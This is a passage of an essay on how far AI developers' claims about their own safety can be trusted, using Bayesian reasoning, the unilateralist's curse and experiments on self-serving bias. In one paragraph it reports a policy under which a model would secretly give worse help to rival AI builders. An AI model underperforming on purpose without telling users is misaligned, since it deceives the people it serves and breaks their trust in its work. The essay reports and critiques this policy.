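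Christensen does allow people to appeal to facts about how they reasoned. If I have checked a simple sum several times with a calculator and a friend gets a different total, I can keep most of my confidence, because people who check that carefully are rarely wrong. I can also dismiss a friend's doubts about what I had for breakfast, because I was there and the friend was not. So a developer may fairly reply that it has seen test results its critics have not, or that it paid hostile reviewers to attack its reasoning before it decided. The first reply helps only on questions the tests bear on.

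Another difficulty is that everyone's beliefs have causes unrelated to the truth. In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Katia Vavova tries to say when such a cause should worry us. She imagines an experiment in which people read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell them that half of the group had seen subliminal messages that made them read the data that way. A participant can't reply that pet therapy does work, so she must have been in the half that saw no messages. The experimenter might also have been primed by something at some time, but she has no such reason to worry, because she knows only that error is possible, while the participant faces an even chance of it.

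Vavova concludes that people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She rejects the more demanding rule that they must revise it whenever they lack independent reason to think they are right, because hardly any belief would survive that. Critics of AI companies therefore need evidence that stakes of this kind usually distort judgements of this kind, which has to come from experiments and the history of other industries. Saying that a developer cannot prove itself unbiased isn't enough. Vavova also points out that nobody can correct for an influence without knowing which way it pushes. If critics have the evidence they need, correction is easier for developers than it might be for people in other cases, because a developer's financial interest pushes towards building.

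### What the developer's word is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on a statement from an interested party. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(developer makes the claim | claim is true) ÷ P(developer makes the claim | claim is false)

A listener multiplies her prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get her new odds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that she starts at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She thinks the developer would make the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so her new odds are about 0.30. That is a probability of about 23 per cent, three points higher than before she heard the developer.

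The size of the movement depends almost entirely on the second number:

| Chance that the developer would make the claim if it were false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 83% |

A developer's reason for making the claim when it is false doesn't affect the arithmetic. A company of liars and a company of sincere people who had talked themselves into the claim could both have a 0.80 chance of making it when it is false. To lower that figure, something has to stop the company from saying, or believing, that it makes the world safer when it does not.

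The probability in the table never falls below 20 per cent. An interested party's word may provide no evidence for a claim, but it counts against the claim only if the party would be less likely to make it when it was true than when it was false. Nobody suggests that about AI developers, so a critic who treats a company's self-defence as a sign of guilt has also made an error.

If the same developer declined to make the claim, the listener would learn much more. It would stay silent with probability 0.05 if the claim were true and 0.20 if it were false, a ratio of one to four, so her belief in the claim would fall from 20 per cent to about 6. This is why admissions against interest are useful. Amodei, for example, had little commercial reason as the head of a leading AI company to concede that being ahead accelerates the field.

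All this applies to an assertion made without reasons. If a developer also gives reasons that the listener can examine, she can judge them on their merits, and a strong enough argument could raise her confidence in the claim from 20 to 90 per cent no matter who made it.

### When several developers each have the only safe plan

If five developers each make the strong claim for conflicting strategies, at most one can be right. Their chances of being right therefore add up to no more than 100 per cent, and the average is at most 20 per cent. The average is below 20 per cent if there is some chance that no strategy is safe, or that two of them are, because all five claims would then be false.

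Hearing all five companies doesn't help a listener choose between them. Suppose she is sure that one of the five is right, has no favourite, and thinks each company equally ready to praise its own plan. Hearing only one company's statement would raise her probability that it is right from 20 to 23 per cent. Once the other four have made the same claim for their own plans, the probability for each company is back at 20 per cent.

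Vavova discusses a real case with the same structure. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to believe in a sharp line between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments, and Cohen thought the two schools equally good. The two groups could not both be right, and he had no independent reason to think the Harvard group was the one mistaken. Vavova thinks he should have become less confident in the Oxford view. He could have kept his confidence if he had known, say, that Harvard's professors were charismatic enough to sway their students and Oxford's were dull.

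An Anthropic researcher could ask what she would now believe if she had taken a job at OpenAI instead. If she would think OpenAI's approach the safest, she is in Cohen's position. But Cohen picked his university for reasons unrelated to the dispute, whereas many people join an AI company because they already agree with it. Those people should worry more about the beliefs they formed after joining.

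A company may also have independent grounds for thinking that its rivals' judgement is worse than its own, such as having a board that can overrule commercial decisions. But it can't assume that it alone takes safety seriously, because its rivals dispute that. None of this affects the weak claim. Frontier developers have mostly not made the strong claim in public, so the argument applies mainly to what their critics say they believe, and to any staff who do believe it.

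### The unilateralist's curse

Even people with no selfish motives can collectively do too much of something harmful. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the episode to illustrate how, when any one of several actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides, so someone acts too often.

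The idea of the unilateralist's curse is borrowed from auction theory. The winner of an auction has often paid too much, because all the other participants thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

In their model, an action has a true value *V* to the world, and *N* actors each estimate it. Each estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, the probability that a given actor wrongly goes ahead is

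*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is smaller than *x*. The probability that at least one of them does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If an action has a true value of −1 and each actor's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, each actor will wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With five independent actors, at least one goes ahead about 58 per cent of the time, and with ten it is 82 per cent. This example assumes that errors are as likely to be too low as too high and that every actor wants only what is best for the world, so the problem would remain even if AI developers had no private interest in the outcome.

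Self-interest and wishful thinking make the problem worse. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, working-paper version) notes that a shared optimism bias would raise the risk of wrong action even for a single actor. The bias also limits how much the actors gain from conferring. The table below extends the five-actor example. In the right-hand column, the actors share their estimates and go ahead only if the average is above zero.

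| Errors of the five actors | At least one goes ahead alone | The average favours going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 1% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 41% | 10% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |
| Independent, but every estimate is 0.5 too high | 84% | 13% |

Correlated errors make the curse milder, because five actors who make the same mistake are in effect one actor. But they also remove most of the benefit of conferring. AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and depend on similar investors, so their errors are probably correlated, and they all have a financial reason to err in the same direction. If they agreed that a step was safe, that would be much less reassuring than the same agreement among people with different interests.

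Actors who can't confer can still correct for the curse. Bostrom and his co-authors advise each one to estimate the action's value on the assumption that all the others have judged it harmful. In one version of their model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54 before acting, and four should each require an estimate above 1. The actors could also vote and abide by the result. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that limiting the vote to those able to act may exclude people who never acquired the means because they had already judged the action a bad idea. A vote among today's frontier developers would have this flaw, since it would exclude anyone who never founded a company because they thought it wrong to build frontier AI.

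The model fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that the value of the action does not depend on who takes it, but the developers' case rests on the claim that it matters who builds powerful AI. It also assumes that once one actor has taken the action, it makes no difference whether others do. Several companies are building at once, however, and each new one must decide whether to join a race that is already under way. A company could make that decision correctly even if the race should never have begun.

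The curse helps explain how the race premise could come true. Suppose most of the people able to start building powerful AI judge it too dangerous, but the most optimistic one starts anyway. The others can then truthfully say that somebody will build it whatever they do, and some of them join in. Each later entrant may have reasoned well, even though the race began because one person was too optimistic. The same could happen at every further step, such as the first decision to let AI systems run AI research without people.

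The model also covers actions that need everyone's consent, with the signs reversed. Suppose a joint pause would really be worth +1 to the world and five developers must all agree to it. If each estimates its value with the same error as before, each wrongly refuses 16 per cent of the time, and the pause fails 58 per cent of the time. The outcome depends on the developer least worried about AI, because one refusal is enough to block the pause.

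An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends acting alone. Bostrom and his colleagues anticipated the objection. They admit that much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, would probably have lost a vote among people with his security clearance. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have cancelled out the curse in the past. Neither reply shows how often acting alone has worked out well. But Ellsberg's example suggests that who votes matters more than whether there is a vote, because many Americans outside the government might have sided with him.

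### Denial inside an organisation

A company's leaders may deceive themselves without any of its hundreds or thousands of employees noticing. The economist Roland Bénabou showed how this could happen in *Groupthink* (2013). In his model, members of a group work on a shared project and receive news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each member can face it or put it out of mind. Those who face it may stop working on the project, while those who deny it carry on. Each member's fortunes depend partly on what the others do. Members also feel better or worse in the present depending on what they expect, so bad news hurts before anything bad has happened.

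Bénabou found that denial is contagious in a group when one member's denial harms the others. If my colleagues ignore a warning and press on with a ruinous project, my prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful for me to face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that denying the news does me 30 units of harm, because I waste effort on a bad project. If my colleagues have faced the facts and stopped, I have to dread a loss of only 10, so I do better to face the facts as well. If they carry on, I have to dread a loss of 100, so denial is more comfortable. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into shared realism or shared denial, and either state sustains itself. When one person's denial benefits the others, it makes the truth easier for them to face, which limits how far denial spreads.

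In a hierarchy, leaders' decisions affect staff much more than any one employee's decisions affect the leaders, so realism and denial both spread from the top. Bénabou also explains why organisations treat dissenters inconsistently. Before any bad news arrives, everyone can see the value of promising to protect people who might bring it, but once it arrives, those in denial would rather not hear it and have a reason to break that promise.

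AI companies meet the conditions for contagion. An employee who decided that the work was too dangerous would have to live with that belief while colleagues carried on, and would suffer in any catastrophe too. Under the race premise, the same applies to the whole industry, because somebody who expects rivals to build the technology anyway gains little safety from facing the danger alone. But the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI often talk about catastrophe, which people in denial about it would be unlikely to do. If they are denying something, it must be narrower, perhaps that their own company is adding to the danger or that its safeguards might fail.

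We cannot use the model to determine which state a given company is in, but it does show that agreement among the staff is weaker evidence than it looks. If five employees had each reached the claim independently, with a likelihood ratio of 1.19 each, their testimony would take the listener who began at 20 per cent to about 37 per cent. If all five had picked it up from the same chief executive, she should go no higher than 23 per cent.

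### When belief in one's own safety becomes a licence

In June 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson applied a similar idea to Anthropic in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*. Thompson sympathises with cynics who say the company's warnings are marketing, but he thinks Anthropic is sincere and that its sincerity is the problem. In his view, the company believes that it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough, so it sees anything that makes it stronger as a gain for safety. It therefore doesn't need to invent excuses for decisions that also suit it.

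Two of Thompson's examples come from the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model that month. The company announced that it would keep all users' data for 30 days, including that of business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It gave safety as the reason, saying the data would help it catch people bypassing the model's safeguards. It said it would not train on the data, but Thompson expects that it eventually will, because such data is so valuable for improving models. Anthropic also said that Fable would give deliberately worse help to people building frontier language models, without telling them. The stated aim was to avoid speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, but those developers are also Anthropic's competitors. The company soon changed the policy so that Fable would openly pass such requests to an older model.

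Thompson calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each such policy is also good for business. His closest comparison is Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and he adds that they often were. He respects and fears the same habit at Anthropic, because people can't opt out of superintelligence the way they can choose not to buy a smartphone.

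Thompson goes too far when he concludes that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. In the documentation he quotes, Anthropic says that rivals do not "necessarily" have commensurate safeguards, so some might. Thompson also counts Anthropic's then-recent fight with the US Department of War over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as a bid for power. If a profitable decision is evidence of self-interest and a fight with a powerful customer is evidence of a desire for control, it is hard to think of a decision that would count against his argument.

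A narrower version of the argument is stronger. When a policy serves both safety and revenue, a company would adopt it whether it cared only about safety or only about revenue. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and outsiders learn almost nothing from the policy about how the company judges. They learn more from decisions in which safety and revenue conflict, but a company that sincerely equates its own success with the world's safety will seldom notice such a conflict.

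## Experiments on self-serving judgement

By Vavova's standard, critics of AI companies need evidence that having a stake in the answer usually distorts judgements like those developers make. Psychologists and economists have looked for this distortion by giving people the same information but different interests and comparing their conclusions.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the early research. Critics had objected in the 1970s that self-serving conclusions need not come from motives. For example, a student who has always done well and blames the exam for one bad mark may be choosing the most likely explanation. Kunda replied by describing how motives could shape conclusions through ordinary reasoning. People who want to believe that they will succeed academically search their memories for past successes and build theories about why their personality suits study.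 They don't notice that the search was one-sided, or that they could have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

Kunda also found that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Anthropic's staff could hardly convince themselves that a model had passed a test it had plainly failed. But they could reasonably hold a wide range of views about the risk from a future system, or about what Google would do if Anthropic closed, so their wishes could affect those estimates more. If Kunda is right, a developer that had deceived itself would still have a well-argued case, because it could not have believed its conclusion without one. Outsiders therefore can't take good arguments as a sign that the developer reached its conclusion impartially.

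### The same file, opposite roles

The best-known experiments use a lawsuit from Texas. A motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no one else saw. The driver had been drinking earlier in the day, and the motorcyclist's claim for pain and suffering looks inflated. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one side. Participants all read the same 27 pages of evidence and say what they think a judge awarded and what settlement would be fair. They then negotiate with someone on the other side, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement.

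In the first version, which Loewenstein and colleagues ran with 160 students in 1993, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and the settlement they considered fair was $17,709 higher. These gaps are large, since the actual award was $30,560. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, give these figures and add that pairs with wider gaps were less likely to settle. But that correlation might have had another cause. For example, stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise.

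Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer dealt with this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by changing when people learned their roles. One group learned their roles before reading the file. The comparison group learned theirs after reading the file and giving their estimates, just before negotiating. The economist David Autor explains the hypothesis in his lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), as the idea that taking in information in a biased way is easier than changing an unbiased estimate later. Among people who knew their roles from the start, the two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. In the comparison group, only 6 per cent failed to settle and the predictions differed by about $6,900, which must have been chance because nobody knew their side when predicting.

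Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, partly because self-serving weighing of the legal arguments explained all of the effect they found. The original result seems more reliable as evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

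Stark and Milyavsky's experiment supports that reading. They gave an updated version of the file to 468 students at twelve American law schools, each acting as a lawyer for one side. When nothing was done to correct the bias, the two sides' predictions differed by $8,172, on an award of $45,840, and that difference could have been due to chance. Their views of a fair settlement differed by twice as much, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. So the students' roles distorted their sense of what was fair more than their predictions of what someone else would decide. If developers are similar, they will predict their rivals' behaviour better than they judge whether they are entitled to impose a risk on everyone.

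The bias also appears quickly. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 students at two leading law schools worked on an insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student arguing for the government, one arguing for the defendant and one acting as the judge. Most had their roles for 40 minutes or less. Afterwards, 50 per cent of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20 per cent of those who had argued for the defendant and 40 per cent of the judges. Students who had known their roles for five days showed about the same bias.

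A gap of 30 points could arise even if 70 per cent of the students were entirely unbiased, as Spamann points out. The gap also doesn't show which side was wrong, because one side might have been right about the case. In the dispute over AI, a campaigner against AI companies has a role that could bias their judgement, just as a developer does. When the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

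Having more information may not make people's judgement less self-serving. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports bargaining experiments in which more background information made negotiators' judgements of fairness more self-serving. Private knowledge may likewise give a developer that wants to build powerful AI more evidence to pick from when justifying that choice.

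### Exaggeration or belief

Participants who take a side might only be exaggerating as a negotiating tactic. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* by paying advisers for accurate private valuations. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. After reporting to both principals, the advisers gave the experimenters a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation of $14 million. Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

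The advisers knew their role might have affected them, but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a further experiment with 112 people, 57 per cent of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 per cent were right.

The way Moore and colleagues paid the advisers made no detectable difference to their bias. Some received a fixed fee, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for future business from the client, but all three groups leaned towards the client. Moore and colleagues concluded that being answerable to a client had affected private beliefs more than money had. If the same is true in AI companies, an employee with no shares could be as biased as one with millions of dollars' worth, and a cap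 on investors' returns like OpenAI's would not remove the bias. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

Moore and colleagues also asked 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms to judge five hypothetical sets of accounts that pushed the boundaries of accepted practice. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The auditors had reason to watch for bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of their consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias. However, the effect was small, and the difference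 between the two groups' own valuations was not statistically significant.

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen separated self-deception from lying in another way. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others only after they had formed a view. The first group more often recommended the investment that earned them the commission. Advisers willing to lie could have done so in either group, so the difference suggests that many in the first group had convinced themselves their recommendation was right.

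People can also persuade themselves by arguing a case. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied this in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) at international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters are used to arguing both sides and know that they could just as easily have drawn the other one. Their factual beliefs still moved towards the side they had drawn, and they became more confident in it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side. Unlike the debaters, Altman and Amodei have argued the same side for years, making the case for their companies to investors, recruits and legislators.

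### What reduces the bias

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case has had the most success. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the Texas file to 98 business students and asked half of them to write down the weaknesses on their side before making their estimates. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent. But the instructions also mentioned that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect and more than defendants expect. Some students may have adjusted their predictions because of this hint, without thinking harder about the case.

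Stark and Milyavsky gave half of their law students much the same exercise. It removed the bias from their predictions but hardly changed their views of what was fair:

| Plaintiff lawyers' average minus defence lawyers' average | No exercise | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The negative figure means that plaintiffs' lawyers predicted slightly lower awards than defence lawyers did, a difference that chance could explain. The exercise seems to help people ask what an impartial judge would decide, but it doesn't seem to make them impartial.

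Practising lawyers may be harder to correct than students. Stark and Milyavsky report that when Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried a similar exercise with lawyers working on real cases, it didn't reduce their overconfidence. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggested that people may resist correction more when they have more invested in the outcome. If so, the exercise may do less for a founder than for a student who has been on one side for half an hour.

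Related exercises ask people to consider the opposite, by giving reasons why their answer might be wrong or describing how events could have turned out differently. Babcock and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced overconfidence, hindsight bias and the habit of reading mixed evidence as support for one's own view. Spamann reports that Schweizer eliminated the bias in 2018 with a more elaborate method, in which participants estimated each ingredient of a probability calculation separately and then saw the result. A developer could do the same by estimating separately how likely rivals are to continue, how much safer its own system would be and how much it speeds up the race. Its interests could still affect each estimate, but outsiders could see which one the conclusion depended on.

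Warnings have done much less. Babcock and colleagues found in earlier work that telling people about the bias did not reduce it. People who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded half of the students in two semesters that they should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, though the estimate was imprecise. So when a developer acknowledges that it might be biased, as Anthropic did in its 2023 essay about its forecasts, outsiders have little reason to think the acknowledgement has corrected any bias.

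Paying people to be accurate has mostly failed too. Moore and colleagues offered only a few dollars, but Engel and Glöckner offered students €100 for predicting the verdict in a simulated criminal case, and the students' bias towards the side they had represented did not shrink. Schwardmann and his co-authors multiplied the debaters' reward for accuracy by ten, but the debaters still persuaded themselves. People who sincerely believe a biased estimate see no reason to change it for a reward.

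Kunda's review suggests that people who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions, but only if they know they will have to do so before they see the evidence. A company might therefore get more careful reasoning from its staff by telling them at the outset that hostile outsiders will examine their decision than by bringing the outsiders in afterwards. But in most of these studies people had no reason to prefer one conclusion over another, so accountability may work less well on people with a stake in the answer.

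### Disclosing the conflict

Professional codes often require people to disclose a conflict of interest, so that others can discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether this works in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates and nobody disclosed this, they suggested about $20. When the incentive was disclosed, they suggested about $24. Participants discounted this advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so their estimates were higher than without the disclosure.

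In the abstract, which Decision Science News reprinted, Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers feel morally licensed to exaggerate once listeners have been warned. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* explains that listeners also find it hard to ignore a figure after hearing it. An outsider who hears a developer put the risk from its system at 12 per cent will probably stay too close to 12 even after allowing for the developer's interests. The experiment is less relevant to whether disclosure makes developers exaggerate more, because its advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and people already know that AI companies make money from AI.

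Professionals' interests also affect how they judge the rules meant to restrain them. Loewenstein and colleagues found that doctors judged conflict-of-interest rules more favourably when the rules applied to financial planners than when they applied to doctors. Financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Loewenstein noted that both industries have generally made their own rules. AI companies have also written most of their own rules so far, and they now propose laws for their industry.

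### Does intelligence help?

Many people at AI companies are exceptionally good at mathematics, but this may not protect them from self-serving judgement. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the law professor Dan Kahan explains that motives can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found this even in expert scientists.

Kahan and colleagues argued in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that skill with numbers can make the problem worse. In their study of about 1,100 Americans, some participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream appears to work if one looks only at the 223, but 75 per cent of users improved, compared with 84 per cent of non-users. People who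 were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same kind of table with labels about gun control and crime. Numerate people did best on this version when the right answer suited their politics, so the two political sides disagreed most among the most numerate participants.

Later attempts to find this effect have had mixed results. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. These results give little basis for saying that clever people are more prone to motivated reasoning, and no reason to think that they are less prone to it.

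Temperament may matter more. Stark and Milyavsky measured how much their students disliked ambiguity and wanted definite answers, and those who scored higher were more biased towards their own side. Only about 14 per cent scored high enough to show a statistically significant bias in their predictions, though most showed one in their views of fairness. Some people at AI companies may therefore be much less biased than average, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones.

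### From students to founders

None of the participants in these experiments ran an AI company. Most were students playing for a few dollars or part of a course grade, and most of the experiments lasted about an hour. Larger stakes could make people more careful or give them more reason to deceive themselves, and small experiments can't show which.

Field studies involve real stakes but are harder to interpret. Stark and Milyavsky describe a 2008 study of some 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61 per cent of plaintiffs and 24 per cent of defendants had turned down a settlement offer that was better than the result they got at trial. Lawyers' experience made no difference to the error rate. But the study left out disputes that settled, so it probably over-represents overconfident people. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay negotiations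 between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The study asked both sides which other school districts were a fair comparison, and it also found self-serving views of fairness. Autor notes that some negotiators may have answered strategically.

The biggest difference between these participants and founders is how they got their roles. Experimenters assign roles at random so that any systematic difference in belief must come from the role. Founders often choose their role because of what they already believe. If the people who found safety-minded AI companies are those who already think such companies make the world safer, they would disagree with their critics even if self-interest had biased nobody. Spamann makes the same point about practising lawyers, whose optimism may partly reflect which side they chose to work for. A founder's faith in the company is therefore weaker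 evidence of bias than the same faith in a student who was assigned that side at random.

The comparison group in the 1995 experiment comes closest to the founder's situation. They read the file and made their estimates before they learned their roles, so their first estimates could not have been self-serving, and they found it much easier to settle. This suggests that what a founder believed before having a stake deserves more trust than what the founder has concluded since, but the analogy is loose. About half of the group were assigned by chance to the side their own estimate did not favour, whereas founders choose the side that fits their beliefs. The group also negotiated straight away, without spending years taking in new evidence from one side. And Anthropic's founders had a stake before they started the company, because several of them had been building models at OpenAI.

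Founders also choose their role, which creates a selection effect. By the logic of the unilateralist's curse, they would tend to be too optimistic even if their interests never influenced their judgement.

It is less clear whether choosing their role makes people hold a belief more stubbornly. A distant parallel is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or reject the offer. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, that did not find that proposers who earn the role offer less than those who get it by chance, an effect economists had long believed in.

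There is better evidence that people differ in whether they want protection from their own bias. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to learn their commission before or after assessing the product. Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30 per cent preferred to assess the product first, which made self-deception harder, but over 40 per cent preferred to learn their commission first, even when it cost them money. A founder has a similar choice when deciding whether to let people with no stake in the company assess the evidence first.

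An experimenter could measure how choosing a role, rather than being assigned one, affects people's judgement. One group would read a file, record an estimate, pick a side and then see new evidence. A second group, who had made the same estimates but been assigned the same sides by lot, would see the same evidence. Any difference in how the two groups revised their estimates would come from the choice. For real founders, the nearest substitute is to compare what they wrote about the risks before they had a company with what they write now, and check whether the evidence that appeared in between justifies the change.

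## Studies of interested judgement in other industries

Drug makers, tobacco companies, banks and oil companies have had to judge the safety or value of things they sold. Researchers have compared their judgements with those of people who had less to gain, or with what happened later. Unlike experimenters, these researchers did not randomly assign who had an interest, so any difference could have several causes. But the people they studied were professionals with careers and large sums at stake, whereas most of the experiments used students.

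### Drug trials

Medicine offers the most evidence, because most trial reports name their funders and many trials address nearly the same question. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

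Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 per cent of sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers that compared results on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

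*Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 review of 30 studies, reports an odds ratio of 4.05 for results that favour the sponsor. The difference from 1.27 is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. A ratio of 4.05 would raise a 50 per cent chance of a favourable result to about 80 per cent.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored trials and others in how well researchers randomised patients or followed them up. Sponsored trials did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting the drug. A reader who checked each trial for the usual faults would therefore have missed whatever made the sponsored results more favourable.

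The 2003 review suggests that companies may compare their product with an unsuitable treatment. A company can run an otherwise sound trial against a weak alternative and truthfully report that its own drug did better. An AI developer could similarly defend its claim to be the safer builder by comparing itself with the most careless company in the industry, but the claim depends on who would actually take its place.

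Recent, prominent trials still usually favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successful treatments more than failures, so both percentages are likely to be higher than they would be for trials in general.

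### What a sponsored result is worth

Several mechanisms could make companies' published trials favourable 1.27 times as often as independent trials, and they have very different implications for whether to believe a sponsored trial. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the drugs tested by independent researchers work, and that a trial favours a drug 80 per cent of the time if it works and 20 per cent of the time if it does not. Half of the independent trials will then be favourable, and someone who sees one of these should be 80 per cent confident that the drug works. Companies' published trials will be favourable 63.5 per cent of the time.

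| Why companies' published trials are more often favourable | Confidence after one favourable company trial |
|---|---|
| Companies test better drugs: 72.5% of them work | 91% |
| Companies leave about 42% of unfavourable results unpublished | 80% |
| Companies' trials favour 47% of the drugs that don't work, instead of 20% | 63% |

The ratio of 1.27 fits three explanations equally well. If companies are good at picking drugs that work, a favourable company trial deserves more confidence than an independent one. If they hide failed trials, each favourable trial is as informative as an independent one, but anyone who counts the published trials for and against will overrate the drug. Who paid for a favourable trial is a reason to trust it less only if companies' trials make useless drugs look effective.

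Lundh and colleagues also found, from six papers, that sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often than other studies' did, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). A better choice of drugs can't easily explain this, and neither can unpublished trials, because the results and the conclusion appear in the same article, so some of the bias probably enters when people interpret their data.

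Comparing drugs of the same type reduces the problem of companies choosing different questions. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials comparing statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. Even in this group, only 20 of the 95 articles that declared industry funding described the sponsor's role. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had taken part, for example by supplying the drug, analysing the data or helping to write the article.

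### Reviews of passive smoking

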